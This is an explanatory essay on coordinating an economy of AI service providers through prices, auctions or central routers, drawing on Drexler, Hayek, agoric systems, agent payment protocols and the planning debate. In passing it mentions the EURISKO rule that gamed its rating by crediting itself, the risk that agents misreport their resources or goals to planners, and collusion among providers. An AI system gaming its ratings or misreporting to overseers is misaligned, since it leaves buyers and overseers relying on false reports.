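# Can prices and trading coordinate an economy of AI service providers?

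## AI services, prices and auctions: the basics

An AI service provider is an AI system, together with its tools and its operator, that does tasks for others in return for payment. Some providers sell to people, and others sell to AI systems. For example, a program with a question to answer can buy a web search from one provider and an analysis from another, then pay somebody to check the result. When many providers trade like this, they form an economy, and something has to determine which of them does what. Prices do this in much of the human economy. It is far from obvious that they can do it among AI systems, and economists have only recently taken up the question. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), note that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool in production, and they ask what happens to markets and organisations once AI systems are economic agents themselves.

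Suppose a user offers $1.00 for a correct report on some question and nothing for a wrong one. The job needs two agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. A search agent finds the sources, using $0.10 of computing, and then a writing agent turns them into the report, using $0.05. If the report is correct 95% of the time and a correct report is worth exactly $1.00 to the user, the work produces an average of $0.95 of value at a cost of $0.15, for a net gain of $0.80.

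That $0.80 is the welfare from the task, which is the total value of the work done minus the cost of doing it, regardless of who receives it. If the search agent charges $0.40 for its part instead of $0.12, money moves from one party to another but welfare doesn't change. Welfare falls if a worse writer gets the job, or if the search agent runs searches that add almost nothing.

### Where the idea comes from

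*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a range of services, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services. Much of the writing on advanced AI in the 2010s had instead pictured a single agent with its own goals. In Drexler's model, AI systems do bounded jobs, such as translating a text, and broad ability comes from combining them. Complex services rely on narrower ones, and some providers specialise in assembling and coordinating the others. The development of new services is also treated as a service.

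Drexler wanted rival providers for safety reasons. Independent developers, evaluators and competitors can check one another's work, and diversity among them makes collusion harder. None of the forty section titles in his report is about prices or markets. To match tasks with providers, he proposed representing every task and every service as a point in a space with many dimensions, training the representation so that each task lies close to the services that suit it, and sending the task to a nearby service. Drexler pointed out that Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend products, at a scale of billions of items and customers.

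A system that worked this way would be a central router (engineers also say "orchestrator"), a single program or model that itself chooses which provider gets each task, without taking bids. Drexler left room for selection criteria other than distance, and price could be one of them, so his account of AI services is compatible with either a market or a router.

Replying to Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson read him as arguing about the lumpiness of tasks, roughly the size of the pieces into which work divides. Hanson also recalled a familiar worry about economies in which a few big firms coordinate in private. The size of the pieces affects where prices are needed. If one company runs both the search agent and the writing agent, the handover between them is an internal instruction and needs no price. General-purpose language models, which spread after Drexler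 wrote, probably make this more common, since the same model can search and write. Providers then often differ in their tools and data.

### What providers sell today

The established market is for access to models. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and post the rate in advance. The OECD working paper *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, which drew on two years of data about models, developers and cloud providers, found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen and that buyers had more developers and models to choose from. It also warned of bottlenecks in data, computing power and skills. With so many models available, some buyers use model routers, programs that read each request and forward it to a model that seems good enough for its price. A model router is a small-scale central router. It takes posted prices into account, but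 the models do not bid for requests.

Payment from one agent to another is newer. The protocol with the longest record is x402, which grew out of work by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and launched in May 2025. It revives "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s for a pay-as-you-go web that never developed. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how it works. A program requests a resource from a server, the server responds with code 402 and a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary verifies the authorisation and settles the payment on a blockchain, nearly always in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar (a "stablecoin").

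According to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, most x402 activity is in developer tools: Firecrawl charges $0.01 for a web-scraping query, Browserbase sells browser sessions, and Freepik sells image generation. All three also accept cards, but x402 lets an agent buy a single query without an account or a subscription.

Several companies released further systems in 2026. In mid-March the payments company Stripe and its partner Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol, which lets programs pay for services such as access to a model. In late April the cryptocurrency exchange OKX released a standard called the Agent Payments Protocol. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* presents it as a way for agents to negotiate, pay for services and pay each other. Google has a narrower protocol of the same name, which verifies that a user authorised an agent's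 purchase. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that Google donated it in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

On 10 June Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, which gives each agent a credential, enforces spending limits and settles small payments by card, bank account or stablecoin. In Mastercard's example, a florist asks an agent to put the shop online, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different sellers within a set budget. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives a smaller example, an agent buying data piecemeal from a website.

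OKX.AI, which OKX opened on 30 June, is the launch closest to a labour market for agents. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes a marketplace where builders list agents and set their prices, and where agents can also post work and look for another agent to do it. For complex work, a software contract holds the payment in escrow, while standard services charge per call. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* lists early sellers including CertiK, whose service assesses a crypto wallet or token before an agent deals with it, and CoinAnk, which sells live market data by the query. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports one OKX executive's forecast that this kind of commerce could be worth a trillion dollars within five years.

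Measured use is very far from that. Hodge counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026. After he removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, $25.62 million remained. An agent and an ordinary scheduled script leave the same record on a blockchain, so Hodge set bounds on the share of the remaining money that came from agents. A permissive test, which accepts any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size, gives 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. A strict test, which also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or purchases from more than one seller, gives 0.6%, or about $150,000. Hodge concedes that even the upper figure could be too low, because both tests exclude agents that keep buying the same thing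 at the same price.

Other counts shrink in much the same way. Levine began with the $24 million that Bloomberg had reported for one 30-day period. Blockchain data for the same period showed roughly $3 million, and an analyst at the data firm Artemis cut that to $1.6 million by removing wash trades, in which a party deals with itself to inflate volume. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which Visa funded and which uses Artemis data, puts x402 at $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026, and the Machine Payments Protocol at about $25,000 over 115,000 payments in its first few weeks. Those totals average about 14 cents per payment for x402 and 22 cents for the newer protocol, although Visa calls the average payment a fraction of a cent. Mastercard gave no usage figures at launch. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift*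 (2026) reports more than 200 participants and a total of just over $1,000 at a build day in Abu Dhabi in late October 2026, where agents bought coffee and paid each other for services.

The means of payment exist, but little money yet moves through them between agents. The trade that does occur is mostly at posted prices, which the seller sets and the buyer accepts or declines. OKX's protocol provides for negotiation, but none of these counts measures auctions among AI providers, so the case for and against bidding has to rest on theory and experiments.

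### Three decisions, and a price for each

Coordinating an economy means deciding who does each task, how much of each service to supply, and which tasks are not worth doing. A manager can decide all of this by judgement, but prices can also determine it with nobody in charge, at least when those prices track cost and quality.

Two search agents offer equally good searches for the $1.00 report, one at $0.05 a pass and the other at $0.07. The buyer picks the cheaper one without needing to know why it is cheaper. Perhaps its operator has spare computers at night.

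The same price also determines how much a buyer purchases. If a second pass raises the chance of a correct report by ten percentage points, it is worth $0.10 to a buyer with $1.00 at stake, who will buy it at $0.05. A third pass would add three points, worth $0.03, so the buyer stops at two. If a data centre then fails and the price of a pass rises to $0.12, this buyer and many others in the same position will stop at one pass, although none of them has heard about the failure. A price signal is a price, or a change in one, that leads buyers and sellers to adjust without knowing its cause. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his best-known argument for markets on price signals.

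Prices can also discourage work that isn't worth doing. Suppose another user values the same report at only $0.12 and offers that much. Providers would be paid 95 times in 100, or about $0.11 on average, but their costs would be $0.15. No provider that knows its costs would take the job, so nobody would have to reject the request.

### Two directions of bidding

A posted price suits a standard service, such as one pass of search. An auction may work better for tasks that vary, such as writing reports, because it sets a new price for each one. Either buyers or providers can bid.

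In one arrangement, providers state the price they want, as builders do when they tender for a contract, and the lowest price wins. Suppose writers A and B each spend 5 cents on computing for the report, and A gets it right 95% of the time and B 90%. Both can ask for just over 5 cents and still cover their costs, so their prices hardly differ, even though hiring B instead of A costs the user 5 cents in expected value. Paying only for correct reports helps little, because A then needs at least 5.3 cents per correct report to cover its costs and B needs 5.6, a difference of only about 0.3 cents.

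In the other arrangement, providers pay for the right to do the task, and the winner collects the user's $1.00 if the report is correct. The right is worth 0.95 × $1.00 − $0.05 = $0.90 to A and 0.90 × $1.00 − $0.05 = $0.85 to B, so their valuations now differ by the full five cents. The winner now also bears the risk of a wrong report, because it has already paid and would get nothing back. Its payment goes to whoever held the task before, here the search agent, which is how value might pass back along a chain of providers.

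Private information is what a provider knows about its own cost or ability on a task but the buyer does not, such as a writer's costs and success rate. An auction is one way to get providers to reveal this information, and how well it works depends heavily on what the winner has to pay.

In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a task is worth $0.90 to A. If A bids $0.90 and B bids $0.85, A wins and pays $0.85, for an expected profit of $0.05. A cannot do better by bidding a different amount. Bidding higher would leave the payment at $0.85, and if B had bid $0.95, A could win and pay $0.95 for something worth $0.90. Bidding $0.80 would lose A the task and the profit. Because A's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays, A does best to bid its true value, whatever B might do.

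In a first-price auction, the best bidder wins and pays its own bid. If A bid its full value of $0.90, it would win but earn nothing. A therefore shades its bid, meaning it bids below its value to keep a profit. If A knows B's value, it bids just above $0.85, say $0.86, and expects to keep $0.04. The search agent receives about the same sum as before, and the better writer still gets the job.

A doesn't know B's value, so it has to guess. Suppose A guesses $0.80 and bids $0.81. B can then win with a bid of $0.82, so the less reliable writer does the report and welfare falls by five cents. Bidders in a first-price auction therefore need to model their rivals as well as themselves. Under the second-price rule they don't need to model their rivals, but A must still know that it succeeds 95 times in 100, and an AI system may well misjudge its own success rate.

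There are broadly three positions on how to organise an economy of AI service providers. The first is to let prices coordinate providers, who bid and trade freely, on the view that each knows its own costs and abilities better than any outsider could. The second is to have a central planner, a router that assigns work directly based on providers' records and test results. The third is to use markets with rules designed in advance. Whoever sets up the auction decides who may bid, how the winner is chosen and what the winner pays, aiming to make honest bids more profitable than dishonest ones.

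## The case for prices: knowledge spread across many providers

The case for letting providers bid and trade freely rests on the claim that the facts that determine who should do a task are spread among the providers, and nobody can gather them all. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic statement of this view. Hayek wrote it during the dispute over whether socialist planners could do without markets, but the argument applies to anyone who has to assign work without knowing what the workers know.

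### Hayek on knowledge and prices

Hayek argued that the facts needed to plan an economy are scattered, in sometimes contradictory pieces, among the people who run the machines and deal with the customers. He granted that a single person with all the facts about resources, methods and wants could work out the best plan by logic alone, but argued that no one ever has them all.

Hayek argued that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, but could not have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as whether a certain machine is standing idle. One of his examples is a shipper who may know no more science than anyone else, but earns a living by knowing which tramp steamers have empty or half-empty holds that week and filling them.

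The distinction applies fairly well to AI services. A provider's average score on a public test is a general fact that a router can look up. The provider's operator may also know that its processors will be idle until morning, or that it already has the documents a task requires.

Hayek thought that reports to a central authority would have to take the form of statistics, which lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details that might decide the matter. He also thought that planners underrated how often things change. In his account, production keeps going because managers make new arrangements every day, such as turning to another supplier when one fails to deliver. Software can report in far more detail, and much faster, than a factory manager could in 1945, so defenders of central routers dispute this part of his argument most.

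Leaving decisions to the person on the spot solves only part of the problem, because that person doesn't know what the rest of the economy needs. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with the example of tin.

Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. The few people who learn of this directly try to buy tin for the new use or to replace what they have lost, and the price rises. A cannery that doesn't know the cause responds to the higher price by moving some of its products into glass. This raises the price of glass, so other users of glass economise. The adjustment spreads to the other substitutes for tin, then to the substitutes for those, and to the goods made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know why it became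 scarcer.

The cannery doesn't need to know why tin has become harder to get, because its best response is the same whether a mine has been lost or someone has found a new use for tin elsewhere. It needs to know how much harder tin has become to get compared with the other materials it could use, and it can learn this from prices. A price is a summary that keeps what matters to each user's decision and leaves out the explanation. The buyers in the earlier example, who cut back to one pass of search after a data centre failed, were responding to the same kind of summary.

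Hayek added that even an all-knowing planner would need something like prices, because it could not rework the entire plan after every small change. It would have to give each resource a number for how much that resource matters elsewhere in the plan, and adjust a few quantities at a time by comparing those numbers.

Hayek argued for this without measurement or proof, and his claims were limited. He said that people "move in the right direction", not that they adjust perfectly, and he accepted that prices work less well as they become more rigid. That matters for AI services, which mostly sell at posted prices. His example was also a uniform good, tin, whose buyers need to know little beyond the price. One writing agent's report can be much worse than another's, and a buyer can't tell which is better from the price alone.

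### What economists have proved

The most famous theorem in favour of markets is the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, any allocation that results from market-clearing prices is Pareto efficient, meaning no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Prices clear the market when every buyer gets what it wants at those prices and nothing with a positive price goes unsold.

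If everyone values services in money, a short proof shows that no other way of dividing up the work produces more welfare than the one reached at clearing prices. At those prices, each buyer has chosen the services that give it the most value after payment, and each provider has chosen the work that gives it the most revenue after costs. No buyer or provider would be better off with its part of another division at the same prices, since each was free to choose that part. When we add up these comparisons over everybody, the payments cancel, because each payment by a buyer is income for a provider. This leaves total value minus total cost, which is welfare, and it can't be higher under the alternative.

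This result depends on several conditions. Everybody has to take prices as given. If one provider owns the only good search index, it may charge $0.12 for a pass that costs it $0.05, and a user who would gain $0.10 from a second pass won't buy it, so $0.05 of welfare is lost. Each party's actions must also affect others only through trade. This condition fails if a search agent sends so many requests to a website that it slows the site down for everyone. Buyers have to know what they are buying, and every service that matters needs a price. In the general version, where people may not value everything in money, each person must also always prefer a little more of something.

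Even when all of this holds, the theorem applies only if prices already clear the market. Such prices don't exist for some combinations of services, and when they do exist, the theorem gives no method for finding them. The resulting allocation can also give one provider nearly all of the gains.

The proof does not depend on who knows what, so it does not address Hayek's argument about knowledge. A separate line of work took up that argument in the 1970s. According to Segal (2006), these economists assumed, as Hayek did, that each participant alone knows its own preferences, and asked how much the participants must communicate. The pioneers were Leonid Hurwicz and Mount and Reiter, who wrote *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974).

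Someone could post a message listing prices and a proposed set of trades. Each trader would privately check whether its own trade is the best it can afford at those prices, then accept or reject the message. If everyone accepts, the trades are efficient, and no trader has had to describe its preferences. The measure of communication is how many separate numbers the message contains.

With K traders and L goods, the message must include L − 1 prices, because only relative prices matter. It must also include L − 1 quantities for every trader except one. Each trader's budget fixes the last quantity, and the omitted trader takes the other side of everyone else's trades. The total is (L − 1) + (K − 1)(L − 1) = K(L − 1), or 900 numbers for 100 traders and ten goods. Work by Hurwicz and by Mount and Reiter showed that no decentralised procedure for verifying efficient trades can use fewer.

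Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, also showed that, under some technical conditions, trade at competitive prices is the only efficient process that reaches this minimum and leaves nobody worse off than before. He compared it with a rule that maximises a particular sum of the traders' satisfaction. That rule needs KL numbers, or 1,000 in the example. Most of his analysis concerns Cobb–Douglas preferences, a simple textbook family in which each trader spends a fixed share of its budget on each good. Nineteen numbers fully describe such a trader, ten for what it owns and nine for its spending shares, so full disclosure by everyone would take 1,900. Prices roughly halve that, a fairly modest saving. The saving can be far larger with more complicated preferences, because the price message still has 900 numbers while a full description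 may need more than anyone could send.

These results hold for classical economies, in which goods are divisible and preferences are convex, meaning that traders like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. A 2004 paper, *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism*, extends them to economies with production. The results also require a rule against encoding many numbers in the digits of one. Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that Mount and Reiter's result is true under some definitions of informational efficiency and false under others. The count covers only the final message, although traders might need many rounds to find the right prices, and the theory assumes that they answer honestly in each round.

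AI services often break the classical assumptions. A buyer can't hire part of a checker, and a search may be worthless without the analysis that follows it. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves a result that also covers these cases.

Suppose a router has to decide which of two users gets the only free hour on a machine. To be certain that the first user should have it, the router needs to find some figure, say $0.75, such that the hour is worth at least that much to the first user and at most that much to the second. It doesn't need to know exactly what the hour is worth to either of them. The figure is a supporting price, because if the hour cost $0.75, the first user would be willing to buy it and the second would be willing to go without. Nisan and Segal showed that, however many users and items there are, any procedure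 that finds the allocation with the greatest total value must also reveal prices that support it, even if everybody tells the truth.

Segal presents this as a formal version of Hayek's insight, and it resembles Hayek's remark that a lone planner would need price-like numbers. A router that always found the best assignment would have gathered enough information to post the prices. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extended the idea to many goals other than total value.

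However, the supporting prices may be far more complicated than a price list in a shop, because they can differ from one user to another and may have to cover every possible combination of items. Three services come in seven combinations (three single services, three pairs and the full set), and L services come in 2^L − 1, which is more than a billion when L is 30. Nisan and Segal proved that even with only two users, finding the best allocation of L items can require a price for every combination. In the worst case, this takes as much communication as one user disclosing its preferences in full, so prices no longer provide the economy of knowledge that Hayek admired. Settling for a good allocation doesn't necessarily help. Auctioning all the items as a single lot achieves some share of the possible value, but guaranteeing a larger share also takes communication that grows exponentially with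 the number of items.

Allocation is much easier when the items are substitutes in a particular technical sense, because one price per item is then enough. When the items are identical, the parties can get very close to the best allocation with little communication. Simple prices are therefore more likely to work well in a market for interchangeable passes of search than in one where buyers assemble long chains of services that are only valuable together.

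The theorem concerns the information that any successful procedure has to uncover. It doesn't prove that markets beat planners, though it is sometimes read that way. A router might uncover the information by questioning the providers, and a market might fail to uncover it.

### Agoric systems

Three decades before Eric Drexler's report on AI services, Miller and Drexler (1988) applied Hayek's argument to computer systems in *Markets and Computation*. They expected that large networks of varied machines and programs would become too complex for any fixed set of central rules, and that knowledge of the important trade-offs would be spread across thousands of programmers. They proposed that programs should buy from and sell to one another, and called such a system agoric, after the agora, the Greek marketplace.

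The traders in an agoric system are "objects", which can be anything from a small routine to a large database. Programmers had already begun to encapsulate objects, so that one could read or alter another's data only by sending it a message. Miller and Drexler regarded encapsulation as a reinvention of property rights. Like property rights, it lets an owner plan without worrying that others will interfere.

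They wanted to extend encapsulation from data to processor time and memory. An ordinary operating system of the period might give each running program an equal turn on the processor. A program could then get more time by splitting itself into several programs, leaving less for the others. If programs had to buy processor time, splitting would not get them more of it for free.

Objects would also charge each time another object used their services. At the time, software companies mostly sold copies, which made it expensive to build on other people's work. Suppose a small program relies on five large components that cost $200 each. Its buyer has to spend at least $1,000, even to use each component once. With a charge per use, the occasional user pays a few cents, the components' authors earn royalties, and writing components for other people's programs becomes profitable. AI agents that pay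 per query today are charged on the same principle.

The companion paper *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) gives the detailed designs. Drexler and Miller sold processor time in very short slices through a second-price auction, so that bidders would not have to guess at rival bids. But they found that a program waiting for the processor can't raise a bid that is too low, because it isn't running.

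The solution was to let a program place its bid on an "escalator", which raises the bid at a fixed rate until it wins. If the price of a slice stays at 20 units, a program whose bid starts from zero and rises by one unit per slice wins about one slice in 20, and a program whose bid rises by four units wins about one in five. Urgent work uses the fast escalator and pays more on average when prices fluctuate, because it has to buy even at the peaks. A program with a task of limited value can place a fixed bid instead, and the task will run only if the price falls far enough.

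Landlords own the memory, set rents by auction, and evict objects that don't pay. An object in regular demand covers its rent from its fees. One that is rarely used but important, such as a plan for dealing with an approaching asteroid, charges a retainer to the objects that rely on it. An object that nobody wants earns nothing and is eventually evicted. The system can therefore clear away abandoned data even when it sits on the machines of several companies that don't trust each other, which was difficult with ordinary methods.

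Retainers also let clients free-ride. If three clients split a rent of $30 equally, each pays $10. But if two of them go through a shared middleman, the object appears to have only two clients, each owing $15. The two who share the middleman then pay $7.50 each, half of what the third client pays. Drexler and Miller proposed to repay retainers out of a surcharge on later use, but the surcharge depends on how much use the clients predict. Under the simplest schemes, heavy users would gain by exaggerating their predictions and light users by predicting no use. Their designs for a market of programs therefore already faced the problem of private information.

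Most programs would be too simple to trade for themselves, so Miller and Drexler proposed business agents, programs that would trade for them. A program that needs a lookup table, for example, would ask a specialist agent, which would compare the available kinds at current prices for memory and processor time and might switch to a different one later. Other agents would choose subcontractors, negotiate contracts or sell information about reputations. A program could limit its spending by attaching an account with a fixed sum to each request, much like the set budget in Mastercard's florist example.

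### Where software suits markets, and where it does not

Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) compares markets of programs with human ones. They thought software had an advantage in preventing theft, because a secure computer system can make it impossible for one object to take another's resources, while human law can only punish thieves and catches only some of them. They also expected no equivalent of pollution, since processor time, memory and bandwidth can all have owners.

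They also thought success would spread faster among programs than among firms. When a firm has a good way of working, the profits go to its owners, and other firms copy the method slowly and badly. A successful program can use its income to buy more processor time and make exact copies of itself. Failure also does less harm, because a program that goes broke doesn't suffer.

Miller and Drexler based their case for real money partly on EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat. Its rules of thumb rated one another for interest, and those with high ratings got more computing time. One rule reached the highest possible rating just by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly. Miller and Drexler argued that a currency which programs cannot create for themselves would prevent this. Useless programs could pay each other in circles, but they would run out of money because they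 would still have to buy processor time from outside.

They were less hopeful about fraud, monopoly, economy-wide booms and slumps, and public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. A computer can block theft without understanding the objects involved, but to stop fraud it would have to understand every promise that one program makes to another and recognise when the promise has been broken. They thought slumps and monopolies might be severe or might never occur, and that only experiments could settle which.

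In some ways, trade would be harder among programs than among people. Programs in 1988 were much simpler than human traders, and a program may be able to escape a bad reputation easily by taking a new name. Miller and Drexler therefore expected buyers to look for sellers with a good record, and newcomers to post a cash bond. They also acknowledged that the protection against theft works only if the lowest layer of the system is secure, because a program running beneath the secure layer can ignore its rules.

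### The early systems, and why they did not spread

A few people had already tried bidding for computer time. In the 1960s, Ivan Sutherland ran a paper-based auction in which users bid tokens for blocks of time, and higher-priority users received more tokens. Users who lost a popular hour could look for a cheaper one.

Reid Smith's contract net (1980) let machines distribute work among themselves. A machine with a task announces it, machines that are free and suited to it send bids, and the first machine awards the contract to the best bidder, which can subcontract parts of the task in the same way. Smith demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensors tracking vehicles, and this procedure became a standard one in research on software agents. But the bids describe a machine's ability to do the task, and no money changes hands.

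Enterprise, a system by Thomas Malone and colleagues, used a similar procedure to share tasks among office workstations, usually giving each task to the machine with the earliest estimated finish time. *Markets and Computation* describes a case in which an urgent theorem-proving program and a less urgent physics simulation both prefer the faster of two machines. The simulation benefits far more from it, because only that machine has special hardware for physics simulations, but Enterprise gives it to the urgent program. With prices, the simulation could pay the theorem prover enough to accept the slower machine, and both would be better off.

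Spawn, a system Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, used actual prices. It sold idle time on a network of workstations through sealed-bid second-price auctions, and programs could divide their funds among the smaller tasks they launched. In experiments with statistical simulations, programs with more funds got a larger share of the machines, so money worked as priority. The researchers also used Spawn to study how prices settle and fluctuate.

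Michael Wellman's market-oriented programming (1993) used a market to solve a planning problem. In his system, called WALRAS, agents state how much they would buy or sell at each price, and an auction for each good adjusts the price until supply and demand match. Wellman applied it to moving cargo over a network with congestion. At first, shippers chose their own cheapest routes and ignored the delays they caused others. After he added carriers that charged for the extra cost of each shipment, the market reached an efficient plan. The result supports the welfare theorem but is a weak test of it, because Wellman programmed his agents to take prices as given.

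All of these systems worked on the problems their designers chose, but none became the usual way to run software. In 1988, Miller and Drexler had already tried to explain why agoric systems did not exist. They argued that better programming tools had let one person or a small team manage larger programs without a market, and that the overhead of accounting and negotiation was too high for small systems. They also noted that the big research networks were academic and had their own informal rewards for useful software. Miller and Drexler expected the need for agoric systems to grow with the size of networks.

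Networks grew enormously, so those reasons can't fully explain what happened after Spawn and WALRAS. Ownership probably explains much of the rest. Malone had argued that the programs in a computer market need not be opportunistic, because their designers can build them to cooperate. Miller and Drexler replied that this works only within something like a single firm. Much computing has stayed inside single firms. A company that owns the machines and the programs can design the programs to report their needs honestly. Payments between the programs only move money around inside the company, and a scheduler can often achieve much the same result with less trouble.

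AI service providers with different owners are closer to the conditions Miller and Drexler had in mind, because their operators have separate interests and cannot order one another to be honest. Language models can also read an unfamiliar offer and negotiate over it, whereas the software objects of 1988 needed a specialist agent to do this.

Trading still has a cost, so Miller and Drexler, following the economist Ronald Coase's account of why firms exist, expected small objects to group together under common management, leaving "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The size of these groups depends on how much a bargain costs compared with what it saves. If an agent spends $0.02 of computing to compare bids for a search pass, it gains nothing by paying $0.05 instead of $0.07.

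## The case for central direction: a planner that can see the providers

Companies already assign most of their internal work by instruction, without taking bids. The strongest argument for treating AI providers the same way is that a planner can learn far more about them than an employer can learn about its staff. It can test a provider on a thousand tasks, keep a full record of the provider's work and copy the version that does best. A planner might then gather much of the knowledge that Hayek thought nobody could gather, which would reduce the need for prices.

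### The socialist calculation debate

The general argument about planning is a century old. Mises (1920) argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a state that owned all the means of production could not use them rationally. His reasoning concerned capital goods, such as machines and steel, which are used to make other things. If the state owns every factory, moving a lathe from one to another is an internal transfer rather than a sale, so lathes never acquire a market price. Without one, planners may know exactly what a lathe can do and still be unable to tell whether its output is worth more than what they gave up to build it.

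This challenge is weak when applied to a single AI company today. Moving a job between two of the company's own agents is also an internal transfer. But the company buys processors and electricity from others and sells reports to paying users, so it can still compare costs with revenue. It would face Mises's problem only if it owned nearly everything it now buys.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. In his scheme, a planning board announces a price for each capital good. Factory managers must take these prices as given, choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel if managers ask for more than there is, and lowers it if steel piles up.

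A company could run its own AI agents this way. Suppose it has 100 processor-hours to share out and announces an internal price of $0.50 an hour. Its agents ask for 130 hours, so it tries $0.60, and they ask for 90. At $0.57 they ask for 100. The hours then go to the agents with the most valuable uses for them, without any money changing hands, as long as the agents worked out their requests honestly.

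Honesty was a weak point of Lange's scheme, because a manager who understates what a factory can produce gets an easier target. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that people will lie to planners about their resources and that there is no good mathematical remedy. AI agents may make better subordinates. Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers could in principle design agents' rewards so that the agents don't shirk, but they warn that developers can't be sure what an agent is pursuing after training. Common ownership removes an operator's reason to lie, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent's report is true.

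In the 1960s Lange went further, writing that if he were answering Hayek again, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He now considered the market's trial and error old-fashioned. *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) defends a similar position with modern computers in mind, arguing that prices lose information and that planners can solve millions of equations directly.

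Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) observe that the collapse of Soviet communism discredited central planning for more than a generation. But the collapse is only indirect evidence about planning by computer, because the Soviet Union never came close to adopting the optimal planning that its mathematicians proposed.

### What a planner can learn about an AI provider

In the earlier example, writing agent A gets 95% of its reports right and agent B gets 90% right. A router without these rates can test both agents on reports for which it already has the correct answers. After 100 trials each, B would still score higher than A about 7% of the time by luck. After 1,000 trials each, this would almost never happen. At $0.05 of computing per report, the 2,000 trials cost $100. Choosing A rather than picking at random gains the user 2.5 cents per report, which recovers the cost of the tests after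 4,000 reports.

A planner can test A on a thousand trial jobs, which is more than an employer can ask of an applicant. Copies of A with the same model, tools and instructions should all behave in much the same way, so one round of testing covers every copy, while an applicant's results would describe only that applicant. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can also use the data from its agents' work to improve them, then duplicate the improvement across all of them.

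Many providers also use the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. If forty sellers of writing services all use one model, the router can learn a good deal about all forty by testing that model. Their private information is then limited to things like their tools, data, instructions and spare capacity.

A router that sees everybody's results can also detect when providers fail together. Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh warn, so a checker that uses the same model as the writer may miss the errors the buyer hired it to catch. This would show up in a shared record of failures but not in the two providers' prices. But if the router overrates a provider, all its users get worse service, whereas separate buyers would probably make different mistakes.

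A company that owns all the agents also has no conflicts of interest to settle through prices. Once it has tested both writers, it gives the report to A.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI strengthens the centre. The model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as those of a chain of cafés. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to invest effort in them, because they would keep the benefit if they left the chain. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them, which multiplies the return on each manager's effort by a factor λ. A second number, α, is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could still get alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this condition is met when coordination raises the return on effort by more than 60%.

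The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café without the manager who knows how to run it, so the model favours local ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this by turning know-how into data that can be transferred. AI also increases the number of sites a headquarters can handle. With ten managers and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 for the model to favour central ownership if headquarters can process information from five sites, but only about 1.24 if it can process information from all ten.

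Some of the evidence for central direction predates modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to decide when each store should mix dough, bake and call in extra staff. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. These cases show that a firm can centralise decisions that once seemed to need someone on site, though both firms still bought their supplies in markets.

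The model leaves out a market in which providers trade among themselves, the alternative that matters most here. Its managers can deal with headquarters but not directly with one another, so it compares only two ways of owning a hub. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, also replies that knowledge can flow outward from headquarters. Much of a franchise's expertise, such as in marketing or supply chains, sits there, and a restaurant owner with good enough AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but still expect centralisation where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

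### The costs of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate the economy so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out who sells what and at what price, bargain over terms, and make sure the seller keeps to them. Managers avoid many of these costs by telling employees what to do, but instruction has its own costs, which rise as a firm grows. A firm should therefore take on more work until organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it on the market.

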